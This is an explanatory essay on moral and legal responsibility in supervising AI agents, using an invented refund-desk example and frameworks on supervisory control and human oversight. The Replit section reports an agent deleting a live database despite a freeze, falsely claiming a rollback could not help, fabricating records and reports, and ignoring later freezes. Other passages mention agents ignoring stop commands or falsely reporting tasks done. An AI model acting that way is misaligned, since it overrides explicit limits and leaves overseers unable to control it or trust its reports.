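# Supervision and shared responsibility when people and AI systems work together

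## What responsibility, performance and supervision mean in joint work

People now share much of their ordinary work with AI systems. A system drafts, sorts, recommends or decides, and a person instructs it, watches it or checks what it produces. Someone then has to determine who did which part, how well each part was done, and who is responsible for the result. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers discuss these questions in different but overlapping terms. Much of their writing concerns supervision, including who set the system's task, who could watch and stop it, and who checked its work.

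A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several actions, using tools, without a person approving each one. For each of 1,000 requests a day, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and payment, and proposes to approve or refuse the refund. An employee reviews the proposals before any money moves. A manager wrote the refund rules and chose the system, and an outside company supplied the model it runs on. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the outside company is the provider. The manager and the employee share the job of supervisor, since the manager set the agent's task and limits and the employee checks its work. One day the agent proposes to approve a large refund to a customer who isn't entitled to it. The employee lets the proposal through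 and the retailer pays.

The case is invented but plausible. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, by the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026), includes a worked example of an AI agent that processes refund requests.

### One refund, several questions

Everyone at the retailer will ask "Who is responsible for this?", but they will not all mean the same thing. An engineer wants to know how the payment got out. The retailer's lawyer wants to know whether anyone owes the money back, and the employee's colleagues may be wondering whether to be angry. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) try to separate these meanings in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*. They start from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's distinction between several senses of the word, and they treat every claim about responsibility as having the form "actor A is responsible for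 occurrence O". Much confusion goes away once a speaker has to specify the actor, the occurrence and the sense of "responsible".

Role responsibility consists of the duties a party holds in advance because of its position. Before the bad refund arrived, the employee had a role responsibility to check proposals, and the manager had one to write rules that covered the likely cases. Porter and colleagues include tasks, moral duties and legal duties in role responsibility, but they allow an AI system only tasks. The refund agent has the task of applying the rules but has no moral or legal duties. Porter and colleagues also say that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties if it is to be reasonable to assign. A retailer that paid its reviewer by the number of requests cleared would fail the last of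 these criteria.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party's conduct contributed to the outcome, whether or not the party was at fault. To decide who counts as a cause, Porter and colleagues use the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the payment system pays whatever an employee approves. Then the agent's proposal, the employee's approval and the manager's decision to let one person approve large sums were together enough to send the money out, and no two of them would have been enough without the third. All three are therefore causes of the refund, but the test doesn't establish which mattered most.

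Calling something a cause does not imply blame, although people hear it that way. Porter and colleagues cite an NHS England document that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it so strongly with blame and liability. They think the worry is overdone. Being a cause is necessary for moral responsibility and, on their account, for liability, but it is not sufficient for either. An investigator can say that the employee's click caused the payment without saying whether the employee did anything wrong.

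Someone is answerable for what happened if others can legitimately demand that they explain and justify it. The retailer can fairly ask the manager, without accusing them of anything, why the rules set no limit on what one reviewer may approve. The manager may have an excellent answer, perhaps that earlier limits held up honest customers for weeks.

A blameworthy party is also at fault, which makes it a fitting target of blame. The employee is blameworthy for the refund if they had time to open the order but approved the payment without looking. Porter and colleagues call this "moral accountability" and say that a person deserves resentment or a demand for an apology only after falling short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care and respect for others. "Blameworthiness" is the safer word because "accountability" has another established use, discussed below.

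Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. In the refund case, the retailer itself lost the money, so (leaving aside any claim against the customer) the question is whether the provider broke a term of its contract and must make good the loss. If the agent had instead refused a refund to a customer with a legal right to one, the retailer would face a claim. The Competition and Markets Authority warns that a business that breaches consumer protection law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and possibly an order to compensate the customers affected.

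In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi describe accountability as a relation between a party that must justify its conduct and a "forum" that supervises the party, questions it and judges its answers. Such relations usually begin when someone delegates a task and wants to know afterwards how it went. Both sides must recognise the forum's authority, the forum must be able to question the party, and its scrutiny must limit what the party can do with the power it has received. In the refund case, the employee is accountable to the manager for the approval. The manager reviews the case log, judges the approval against the written refund rules, and may respond with retraining or a warning.

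Novelli and colleagues define accountability in terms of answerability. The two are close, but they differ when a demand for reasons would be legitimate and nobody has the standing or power to press it. If the manager is also the shop's sole owner and wrote a careless rule, the owner may well be blameworthy, but no one inside the business can call the owner to account. Novelli and colleagues insist that being accountable only to oneself does not count. Conversely, under strict liability, which requires no fault, a company can have to answer and pay even though no one in it did anything morally wrong.

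### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually put two conditions on moral responsibility, both of which go back to Aristotle. The control condition, as Porter and colleagues state it, is that the person could practically have chosen not to be a cause of what happened. The knowledge condition is that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Someone who meets both conditions, and who was in fact a cause, is responsible for the outcome in the sense that it is reasonable to ask for their reasons. To be blameworthy, the person must also have failed to meet a duty or standard.

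Porter and colleagues apply the conditions to a collision at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it will hit another vessel. The connection drops before the operator can act, and the ship switches to its own collision-avoidance system. Salt on the cameras has degraded the system's images, and it fails to classify the other vessel in time. Several of the other vessel's crew die. The operator was supposed to avoid the collision and did not send the signal that would have done so. But the operator could not send it, so this omission fails the control condition and the operator is not morally responsible for it. The operator might still have been able to warn the other crew. If so, failing to warn them is a separate omission that may satisfy the control condition. The ship's owner could probably have foreseen that badly maintained cameras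 would make a collision more likely once the ship was sailing itself.

The same questions apply to the employee who reviews refunds. Control depends on whether the employee could stop the payment, or whether the "reject" button only sent the request back to the agent for another try. Knowledge depends on what the employee could see. If the refund was wrongful because of the purchase date, and the review screen left that date out, the employee approved the refund without knowing it was wrongful, which raises the question of who designed the screen. Both conditions come in degrees, so an employee with a little time and a partial view of the case may bear some of the fault but not all of it.

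An AI system can make both conditions harder to meet at once, since the people around it may neither control a particular decision nor foresee it. The most disputed question in this literature is whether this can create a "responsibility gap", a harm for which someone seems answerable although nobody meets the conditions.

### Performance is a separate matter

How well a party did its part is a separate question from who is responsible for the outcome. Suppose the customer forges a repair shop's report so skilfully that no reviewer could spot it. The agent applies the rules correctly and the employee reads every document, but a wrongful refund still goes out. Then suppose the employee spends a day approving proposals unread, and by luck all of them are correct. Only the first case causes a loss, but the employee's work in the second should worry the manager much more.

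Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, and it has already come up in discussions of automated driving. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, reports an argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that people who use self-driving cars all impose much the same risk on others, and that only bad luck distinguishes those whose cars hurt someone. They think singling out the unlucky users would be unfair, so they would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. One can reject this remedy and still accept the point about luck, which makes a single bad refund weak evidence of how carefully anyone was working.

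Performance also applies to a party that cannot be blameworthy. The retailer can measure how often the refund agent gets its task right without taking a view on the agent's moral standing. The measurement does have to account for what the task was. If the manager's rules failed to mention that sale items are non-returnable, an agent that follows those rules and approves a refund for a sale item has performed well, even though the refund is wrong and the manager performed poorly. Novelli and colleagues mention a relevant distinction between procedural accountability, where a forum asks whether a party did the work properly, and outcome accountability, where it asks how things turned out. A party may do well on one and badly on the other.

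### Why supervision

Nyholm offers a principle for deciding where to look for responsibility when there are so many parties and so many senses of the word. Writing about automated cars and military robots, he objects to a habit among ethicists of describing such machines as if they acted on their own. He ranks kinds of agency by what the agent is able to do. A very simple robot pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A more sophisticated agent does so within rules, and some of these agents are also watched by an authority who can stop them or take over, which Nyholm calls "supervised and deferential" agency. He distinguishes this from responsible agency, which requires the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and then defend that conduct or change it.

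He argues that automated systems have a supervised kind of agency, in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the systems do. In his view, the right model is therefore a partnership in which some members have authority over others, and responsibility goes to those with authority even when they do little of the work. One of his illustrations is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the robbing, but the adult had the idea and stands by to give orders. Hardly anyone would excuse the adult just because the child did more.

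In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that current AI systems are supervised agents and agrees about who is responsible in cases like this, but he denies that the person and the AI system are partners. He argues that an AI system lacks the capacities needed to act jointly with someone, as two people do when they go for a walk together rather than merely happen to walk side by side. He would explain the person's responsibility more simply, as responsibility for using something as an instrument, the way a person can use an animal.

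The two accounts agree about a lone driver in an automated car, but they may differ over the refund, where supervision is divided. If the agent is a junior partner, the employee who oversees it every day looks like its senior. If it is an instrument, its user seems to be the retailer, acting through the manager who chose it and set it to work, and the employee looks more like someone posted beside another person's machine. This is a reason to be wary of inferring responsibility from the word "supervisor" alone. Nyholm recalls that after a fatal crash in May 2016 involving a car in its "autopilot" mode, Tesla stressed that its customer is "always in control and responsible". A manufacturer's statement cannot settle whether a driver is in fact in control.

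### The employment analogy and its limits

Supervision is a familiar basis for attribution in employment. Whoever assigns work, directs it and checks the result is responsible for it, including the parts they didn't do themselves. This is because a person who can direct work can usually prevent its failures, and because outsiders need someone to go to besides the person who last handled the work. Under the legal rule of vicarious liability, the employing organisation must also pay for certain wrongs its employees commit, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

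The Competition and Markets Authority says a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it would be for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For agents that handle refunds, it advises having someone with appropriate experience regularly review their interactions with customers, and check in particular that their decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due.

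This is hard to fault as guidance for retailers, but it is weaker as a theory, most obviously because an AI system is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, addressed this in a non-binding statement of July 2026. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) summarises it in *AI and liability*, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, although an employer can be for an employee who misuses one negligently. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because consumer law places duties directly on the business, which can breach them through whatever it uses to deal with customers. Its liability for those breaches does not depend on a wrong by another legal person.

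Punishment doesn't work on the agent either. An employee who approves refunds without checking them may lose a bonus or a job, and knowing this is part of why employees take care. The retailer can rewrite the agent's prompts, as the Competition and Markets Authority recommends when problems appear, or switch the agent off, but these are repairs rather than punishments.

Instructions create a less obvious strain, because a manager learns less from asking an AI agent how it understands a rule than from asking a clerk. A manager who tells a new clerk that faulty goods are always refundable, but unwanted goods only within 30 days, can ask how the clerk would treat a working kettle that a customer calls "faulty" because the colour is wrong. A sensible reply is decent evidence of how the clerk will handle similar complaints. An AI agent may give the same reply and then decide differently when a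 customer words the complaint in another way. Porter and colleagues attribute part of this uncertainty to what they call underspecification. Machine-learning systems reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, and can fail on unusual cases after doing well on the kinds their training covered. Clerks misunderstand rules too, but managers have long experience of how people misunderstand them. With an agent, they have to use a sample of its decisions to infer how it interpreted the rule.

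Another important difference is that a clerk who misreads a clear rule takes some of the blame, which reduces the manager's share, while the agent takes none. Porter and colleagues conclude that liability and moral responsibility must then trace back to the people and institutions around the system, unless one accepts that responsibility can disappear.

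## How supervision divides the work and its failures

The manager and the employee at the refund desk both supervise the AI agent, but they do different things at different times, and one can make a mistake without the other making one. Engineers had to describe this kind of divided job long before anyone built a refund agent, because the operators of power plants and aircraft were spending less time controlling machines by hand and more time overseeing computers. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a widely used description.

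### Sheridan's five functions

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) uses "supervisory control" for work in which a person directs a partly automatic process through a computer. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor.

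The supervisor's work follows a cycle. The supervisor first plans what the computer should do and when to shut it down, then instructs it (later versions say "teaches"). While the computer works, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments. If something goes wrong, the supervisor intervenes, interrupting the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or take over by hand. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from what happened to plan better.

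At the refund desk, the manager plans by deciding which requests the agent may handle, what customers are owed and which cases are too risky to automate. Teaching involves more people. The manager writes the rules into the agent's instructions, a technician connects the agent to the order records, and the provider trained the model before the retailer used it. The employee monitors by reading the agent's proposals and intervenes by rejecting one. A bigger intervention, such as switching the agent off, may need the manager, which is a problem if the manager is away.

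Learning from errors is the function most easily lost when an employee and a manager divide supervision of an AI agent, because the employee sees the errors but only the manager can change the rules. Suppose the agent keeps approving refunds on sale items. The employee notices the pattern and rejects each refund but never tells the manager. The employee has monitored the agent well, but it will make the same mistake next month. Neither person has neglected an assigned task, unless the manager had made reporting such patterns part of the employee's role.

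A longer list of the supervisor's tasks, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), puts diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. With an AI agent, diagnosis can be a separate job. An employee who spots a wrong proposal often can't tell whether a vague rule, an outdated order record or the model caused it, and may need logs that only the provider has.

Sheridan and Hennessy also say that the steps happen at different speeds. Adjustments during monitoring happen almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a moderate delay, and lessons take longest to affect the plan. At the desk, these delays might be a few seconds, an afternoon and a month. If the manager had a month to do something, it would be unfair to blame the employee for failing to do it in seconds.

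Machines can also take over some of these functions. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that in nuclear power plants, automatic safeguards respond to the most extreme abnormalities, while the human supervisor follows up and manages lesser failures. The retailer's payment system could similarly block any refund larger than the original purchase. Somebody still has to choose that limit, so part of the job, and the responsibility for getting it right, moves from intervening to planning.

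### Four ways to share the decisions

A retailer can divide refund decisions between an AI agent and a person in at least four ways, which differ in how much the agent does before the person has to act. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-point scale to describe such differences. According to *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a set of study notes, at the low end of the scale the computer offers several options. Further up, it suggests one option for the person to carry out, and near the top it acts unless the person vetoes it in time.

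The most cautious retailer has the AI system advise and a person decide. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order and tells the employee that the customer seems entitled to £80. The employee looks at the evidence, decides whether to pay and how much, and enters any payment. The agent still chooses which facts to show the employee. The employee therefore has a duty to form their own judgment, and "the agent recommended it" is a poor answer if the order record was one click away. The manager has a duty to make the record that easy to reach. Sheridan and Hennessy say that a supervisor's system should ideally provide all the information a decision needs but no more, in the most understandable form, and should draw attention to conditions that may require action.

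When a person approves each action, as at the original refund desk, the agent prepares the whole transaction, including the amount, the destination account and a message to the customer. The employee decides only whether it goes ahead, and may never consider an option the agent didn't propose, such as repairing the goods. The agent also decides what to do before making a proposal, for instance whether to ask the customer for a photograph. The employee is responsible for checking each proposal before approving it, and the manager for specifying which steps need approval and providing enough reviewers. One reviewer handling all 1,000 daily proposals in an eight-hour shift would have less than 29 seconds for each, and nobody can stay equally attentive for the whole shift.

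A busier retailer might let the agent pay refunds itself while the employee watches a live list and can stop any payment. The agent then decides every case, and the employee decides when to step in. Most complaints against the employee will be about refunds they failed to stop, and those complaints are fair only if the stop works. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher whose AI agent began deleting her email in bulk. She noticed and sent stop commands from her phone, as a supervisor should, but the agent continued until she terminated the process manually. At the refund desk, the employee must watch the list and step in when a payment looks wrong, and whoever sets up the desk must test the stop and delay payments long enough for someone to use it.

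If the retailer relies on rules set beforehand and inspection afterwards, nobody watches individual refunds. The agent handles whatever the rules allow and passes on the rest, and an inspector reads the results at the end of the week. People set the rules, decide the exceptions and make the corrections, while the agent decides every ordinary case, including how the rules apply to situations their author never imagined. The manager has to write rules that work without anyone watching, and the inspector has to read enough results to notice when they don't. The retailer must also correct the agent's mistakes, because customers who were wrongly refused a refund are still owed their money.

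One process can combine these arrangements. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* describes an agent that settles small invoice discrepancies alone and sends unusual cases to a person, while changes to a supplier's bank details go through a separate check outside the agent's control. A label such as "human approved" would hide these differences. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, tells ITPro that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, the executive who approved the agent's role is responsible for that design, and an employee who reviews an exception is responsible for the decision they were actually able to make. This view suits a software supplier because it places responsibility on the customers who own the processes, but it seems right about the employee.

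### Specify, run and inspect

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) start from Sheridan's functions and argue that supervising AI agents has to rely much more on rules set beforehand and inspection afterwards. An agent that takes many small steps is useful because nobody has to approve each one, so monitoring it closely defeats the purpose. If people watch only the overall pattern of its actions, they may not recognise a harmful one until the harm is done. Most of the useful supervision therefore moves to planning and teaching before the run and learning after it. Baum and colleagues keep live intervention, but they want the advance rules to specify when the agent must call a person in.

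In the main example, an agent manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings one at a time, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would never have agreed to this pattern, but could not have seen it from any single refusal.

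To guard against such drift, the supervisor writes a "normative agenda", an explicit statement of the conditions under which the agent acts. It first states the agent's purposes and which takes priority when two conflict. The refund agent's purpose might be to give customers what they are owed under the law and the shop's policy, with accuracy taking priority over speed. The agenda also limits the agent's authority, for example by allowing it to refund up to £100 to the original card but never to a new account.

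The agenda also lists considerations, which are the values and commitments that should guide the agent when no rule settles a case. The manager might write that customers should not lose refunds because they struggle with online forms. Finally, the agenda needs escalation triggers, which tell the agent when to hand a case to a person. Baum and colleagues suggest uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and drift across many cases. At the desk, triggers could include a customer's mention of an injury or a sudden rise in refusals.

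Writing down the agenda doesn't make an agent follow it, so Baum and colleagues rely on three kinds of mechanism during the run. Alignment shapes the model's dispositions. Internal containment restricts what its decision process can do, for instance by blocking certain tools. External containment puts barriers and monitors around the agent, including automatic hand-offs to a person. If none of the available mechanisms can make the agent respond to the agenda, the supervisor has only stated an intention and is not yet overseeing the agent.

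The supervisor then inspects the agent's record against the agenda. Some findings will concern the supervisor. The research leader, for example, might discover a commitment to students that the written rules left out. The supervisor also finds cases in which the agent had to choose between considerations that nobody had ranked, and people affected by the agent get a chance to object. The supervisor revises the agenda and the agent runs again. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. Short reviews can follow each working period, while longer ones are used to find patterns across many cases.

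The cycle depends on the technology as well as the supervisor. A person must be able to read the agent's record, and a revised rule must take effect without retraining the whole model. Baum and colleagues think deployment of a high-risk system should wait if it can't meet such requirements. They also admit that a firm could do all of this for show, producing agendas and inspection records that change nothing.

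### Four failures and who must answer

Baum and colleagues identify which party must answer for each way the cycle can fail. The table applies their scheme to the refund desk.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example at the refund desk | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The supervisor writes an incomplete or unsuitable agenda | The rules omit the ban on returning sale items | The supervisor |
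| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can follow | The manager extends the return period to 60 days, but the system goes on giving the agent the old limit | The provider |
| Compliance | The system fails to keep the agent's behaviour within the agenda | The agent pays £400 despite a clear £100 limit | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly reads the agent's record against the agenda | The employee signs off the weekly log unread | The supervisor, or the provider if the system's records make proper inspection impossible |

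The last column is about answerability, although a supervisor who skipped an inspection out of laziness will probably deserve blame as well. Baum and colleagues also hold that a supervisor who did everything properly must still account for harm that occurs within their role, a position they call strict moral answerability. The provider may also have to account for the same harm.

Translation and compliance failures can look identical to a customer, who sees only that the agent broke the shop's rules. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out whether the current rule reached the agent in a usable form. Baum and colleagues find the evidence for compliance failures in deployed agents especially striking. They cite tests in which Shapira and colleagues catalogued eleven kinds of failure in live agents, including reports that a task was complete when the underlying system showed otherwise.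 Such false reports can also mislead an inspector who relies on the agent's own account of its work.

Holding the provider responsible for both failures makes sense when it supplies everything between the agenda and the agent's actions, but retailers often supply some of it themselves. Suppose the retailer's technician connected the agent to the payment system through an account with no spending limit. When the agent pays £400, it departs from the agenda, and the provider owes an explanation. But a limit on the account would have stopped the payment, and the retailer chose not to set one. Baum and colleagues count such restrictions among the mechanisms that bind an agent to its agenda, so by their reasoning, whoever controlled the restriction should answer for its absence.

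### What one supervisor leaves out

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out cases in which several people share the supervision, agents interact with one another, or the supervisor is an institution. They expect further work to extend the account to these cases, but it does not yet cover most ordinary firms, including the retailer.

A single supervisor who inspects the results can also change the rules. At the retailer, those jobs are split. The employee may report every week that the agent misreads complaints about faulty goods, but in a log that the manager has no duty to open. The employee has inspected properly and the manager once wrote reasonable rules, yet the reports don't reach the manager. The table doesn't cover this failure. The best candidate to answer for it is whoever designed the two jobs, who may be a more senior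 manager who has never seen the agent.

Several supervisors can also give conflicting instructions. For example, the finance department may tell an agent to keep refunds down while customer service tells it to give customers the benefit of the doubt. The agent has to settle each conflict, and it may do so in a way that neither department chose. This would plainly be a specification failure if one person had written both instructions, but when two departments wrote them, each can truthfully say that its own instruction was sound.

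The retailer also decides how many reviewers to hire and how much time they get. Baum and colleagues recognise that a deployer has a separate duty to assign a competent supervisor, and that an employer's policies may restrict what a supervisor can write into an agenda. But they don't work out how the institution's responsibility relates to that of the people inside it. If the employee signed the log unread because the retailer had cut the inspection team from four people to one, a table that lists "the supervisor" has the wrong party, or at least leaves one out.

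Supervision can also miss problems that arise from how agents interact. Suppose the retailer runs a second agent to detect fraud, which flags customers who make repeated claims. The refund agent treats a flag as grounds for refusal. Refused customers claim again, and the fraud agent counts the new claims as further evidence against them. Both agents keep within their limits, and inspecting each one separately could reveal nothing wrong, so someone needs to be responsible for inspecting them together.

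Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make, quoted in ITPro, wants every important AI workflow to have a named owner with the power to change or suspend it. At the retailer, one person would be responsible for making sure that inspection results reach the rule-writers and that departments don't contradict each other. Customers and colleagues would have someone to question, although the owner would not necessarily be at fault.

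### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin tried building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had already declared a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes. The agent then told him that a rollback would not recover the data, but he recovered it.

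Most of the public detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (the data behind a live app) and called this unacceptable.

Huang's interpretation separates the levels of task, operations and outcomes. Lemkin authorised the task, which was to build an app. The agent carried it out through many small operations, each plausible on its own. Together they caused the harm, and nothing in the system checked whether Lemkin had meant to authorise the whole sequence. Huang writes that a record might contain forty-seven approvals without showing where they lead.

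This danger is real, but it doesn't describe the deletion very well. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin's screenshots show the agent attributing the loss to one command that it ran without permission. A file of standing instructions already prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. The agent's output is weak evidence, since it was wrong about the rollback, and its claim to have "panicked" explains little. But if its account of the command is right, Replit could have prevented the loss with a check on individual operations that made the agent wait for a person's approval before it altered live data.

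Huang's interpretation fits the false reports better. Huang says that the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage from the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) gives a different order of events, in which Lemkin complained of fake data, fake reports and false statements about a software test before he discovered the deletion. It mentions the 4,000 fictional people separately, without a date. In that order of events, the false reports were already undermining Lemkin's supervision while the database was intact, because he was judging the project by evidence that the agent had made up.

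Lemkin's written rules required a person to approve each action, but the agent could act without approval. According to his firm's account on SaaStr, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Replit also used the same database for testing and for the live app, and Lemkin's firm accepts some fault for never having imagined this. On July 20, after the deletion, Lemkin tried another freeze, and The Register reports that he complained the agent broke it within seconds.

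In Baum and colleagues' terms, the deletion looks mainly like a compliance failure, because the instruction was clear, the agent did not follow it, and nothing on the platform blocked the deletion. The freeze may also have involved a translation failure, since Replit gave users no way to turn it into an enforceable restriction. The provider side would be responsible for both failures, but it included more than one company. Replit supplied the agent's access to the database, and heise online identifies the underlying model as a version of Claude, which Anthropic makes. Lemkin's firm would be responsible for giving the agent access to real records without checking how Replit stored them.

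Lemkin could have checked the agent's false statement about recovery, since, as The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that also covered database changes. But users naturally ask the agent how the service works, and according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Lemkin later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the statement, though he thought the rest would have happened anyway. The lasting damage was modest. Heise online reports that the app was a demonstration, that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work and that Replit was to compensate him.

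Replit responded by separating development and production databases and working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. This is a much stronger protection than a warning in capital letters because it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

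The refund desk can't use that solution, because moving money is the agent's job, and Huang's worry about accumulated steps is more serious there. Suppose a customer claims £90, which is below the £100 limit, for a different item every three days, each time with a convincing photograph. The employee checks and approves twenty such claims over two months, and the retailer pays out £1,800 that the manager would never have authorised as a single sum. Huang reports that some software tools now have users approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code. For refunds, the manager could start by capping what the agent may pay any one customer each month.

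## What a supervisor needs before responsibility can attach

A retailer can name a supervisor for every part of the refund desk without any of them being able to supervise it. A supervisor may have no time to read the AI agent's proposals, or no real power to reject them. If a bad refund then goes out, the job title alone is a poor reason to hold the supervisor responsible.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the harm (causal power), they know about the danger and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry out the action (self-control), and they want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions).

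### Four conditions at the refund desk

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a supervisor needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may need only the ability to disregard its output and report the problem. For the refund reviewer, rejecting a proposal has to stop the payment, as with the control condition described earlier.

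Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Examples include a broken stop button and a workplace where others ignore the supervisor's interventions by default. The second is harder to spot because the software works. If the finance team reverses every rejection as soon as a customer complains, the reviewer's decision changes nothing. An unattractive option is still a real one. Rejecting a refund may mean staying late to write to the customer, but the reviewer can do it.

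Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The reviewer needs the purchase date, the refund policy and some idea of what happens after a rejection, such as whether the customer can appeal, but doesn't have to understand how the model works. They may also need to see the evidence the agent used. If a customer's photograph was too dark to make out and the review screen shows only "damage confirmed", the reviewer understands the agent's conclusion but can't tell that the photograph doesn't support it.

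A person has self-control, in this sense, if they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can an uneventful job. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. In the seventh hour of a shift, the refund reviewer may have a complete record on the screen and a working button but no longer be attentive enough to use them.

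Fitting intentions are the ones the role calls for. The reviewer should want to prevent wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals, while giving reasonable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person's considerable power and knowledge make things worse.

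Ordinary conflicts of interest are more likely at a retailer. The reviewer might also be a salesperson whose monthly figures fall with every refund. Paperwork can also give reviewers a reason to approve doubtful cases, if they must write a report after each rejection but not after an approval. Sterz and colleagues make this point about accountability in general. Having to explain their decisions can make people more careful, or merely more reluctant to override the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

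### Responsible but ineffective

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer is ineffective but still responsible if they could have stopped a bad refund, knew it was bad and were thinking clearly, but didn't care enough to stop it. This seems right, because not caring shouldn't be an excuse. A conscientious reviewer whose rejections have no effect is neither effective nor responsible for failing to stop the payment.

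Sterz and colleagues require the supervisor to have sufficient knowledge. Read literally, this condition excuses a reviewer who could open the order record with one click but never does, because the reviewer didn't know that the refund was wrongful. Porter and colleagues' version, described earlier, handles the case better because it includes what a person could reasonably have foreseen. One can also apply the three conditions to the reviewer's earlier decision not to open the record. The reviewer was able to open it, knew that doing so was part of the job and chose not to. An investigator should therefore find out what the reviewer could have learned in the time available as well as what they knew when they clicked "approve".

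Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A glance may be enough for a £15 refund but not for one of £5,000. They also accept that several people can be responsible for the same risk. If the manager also had the power and knowledge to prevent a bad refund, giving the reviewer a better screen doesn't reduce the manager's responsibility.

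### Meaningful human control

These four conditions concern the supervisor. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a broader test in 2018 for the whole arrangement of people and machine. An automated system is under "meaningful human control" if it meets two conditions, which Baum and colleagues call tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons had been different. An agent that approves every request under £50 fails this condition. It will pay many customers who are owed money, but it would have paid them even if they were owed nothing.

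Tracing requires at least one person, in the system's design or operation, who understands what the system can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it. At the refund desk, this understanding is divided. The provider's engineers know the model but have never read the shop's policy, the manager knows the policy but not how the agent interprets it, and the reviewer sees individual cases. Their combined knowledge doesn't obviously meet the requirement that one person understand the system. The manager could come close to meeting it by watching the agent handle a few hundred varied requests before launch, since a person can learn a system's limits without learning its inner workings.

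The two conditions don't specify which reasons the system should track. Baum and colleagues turn to later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who distinguish reasons by their distance from the action. Proximal reasons are narrow and close in time, like a driver's reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and include plans, values and the commitments that go with a role. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield well without following the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

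A refund agent can make the same kind of mistake. The shop has a 30-day limit because it doesn't want to take back worn clothes. A customer who has been in hospital returns a coat, still sealed in its bag, on day 31, and the agent refuses the refund because it responds to the date but not to the purpose of the limit. Baum and colleagues propose using the supervisor's normative agenda to make distal reasons explicit enough for an agent to track.

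An agent can track someone's reasons even when those reasons are bad. If the finance director wants to pay out as little as possible and the agent complies, a person is in control, but customers lose money they are owed. The retailer therefore has to decide whose reasons the agent should track. Good tracking also doesn't show that the reviewer is effective, because the agent might follow the manager's reasons closely while the reviewer pays little attention. And a reviewer who meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions may be overseeing an agent that tracks those reasons poorly, in which case they will constantly have to reject its proposals.

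### What happens when supervisors have fewer choices

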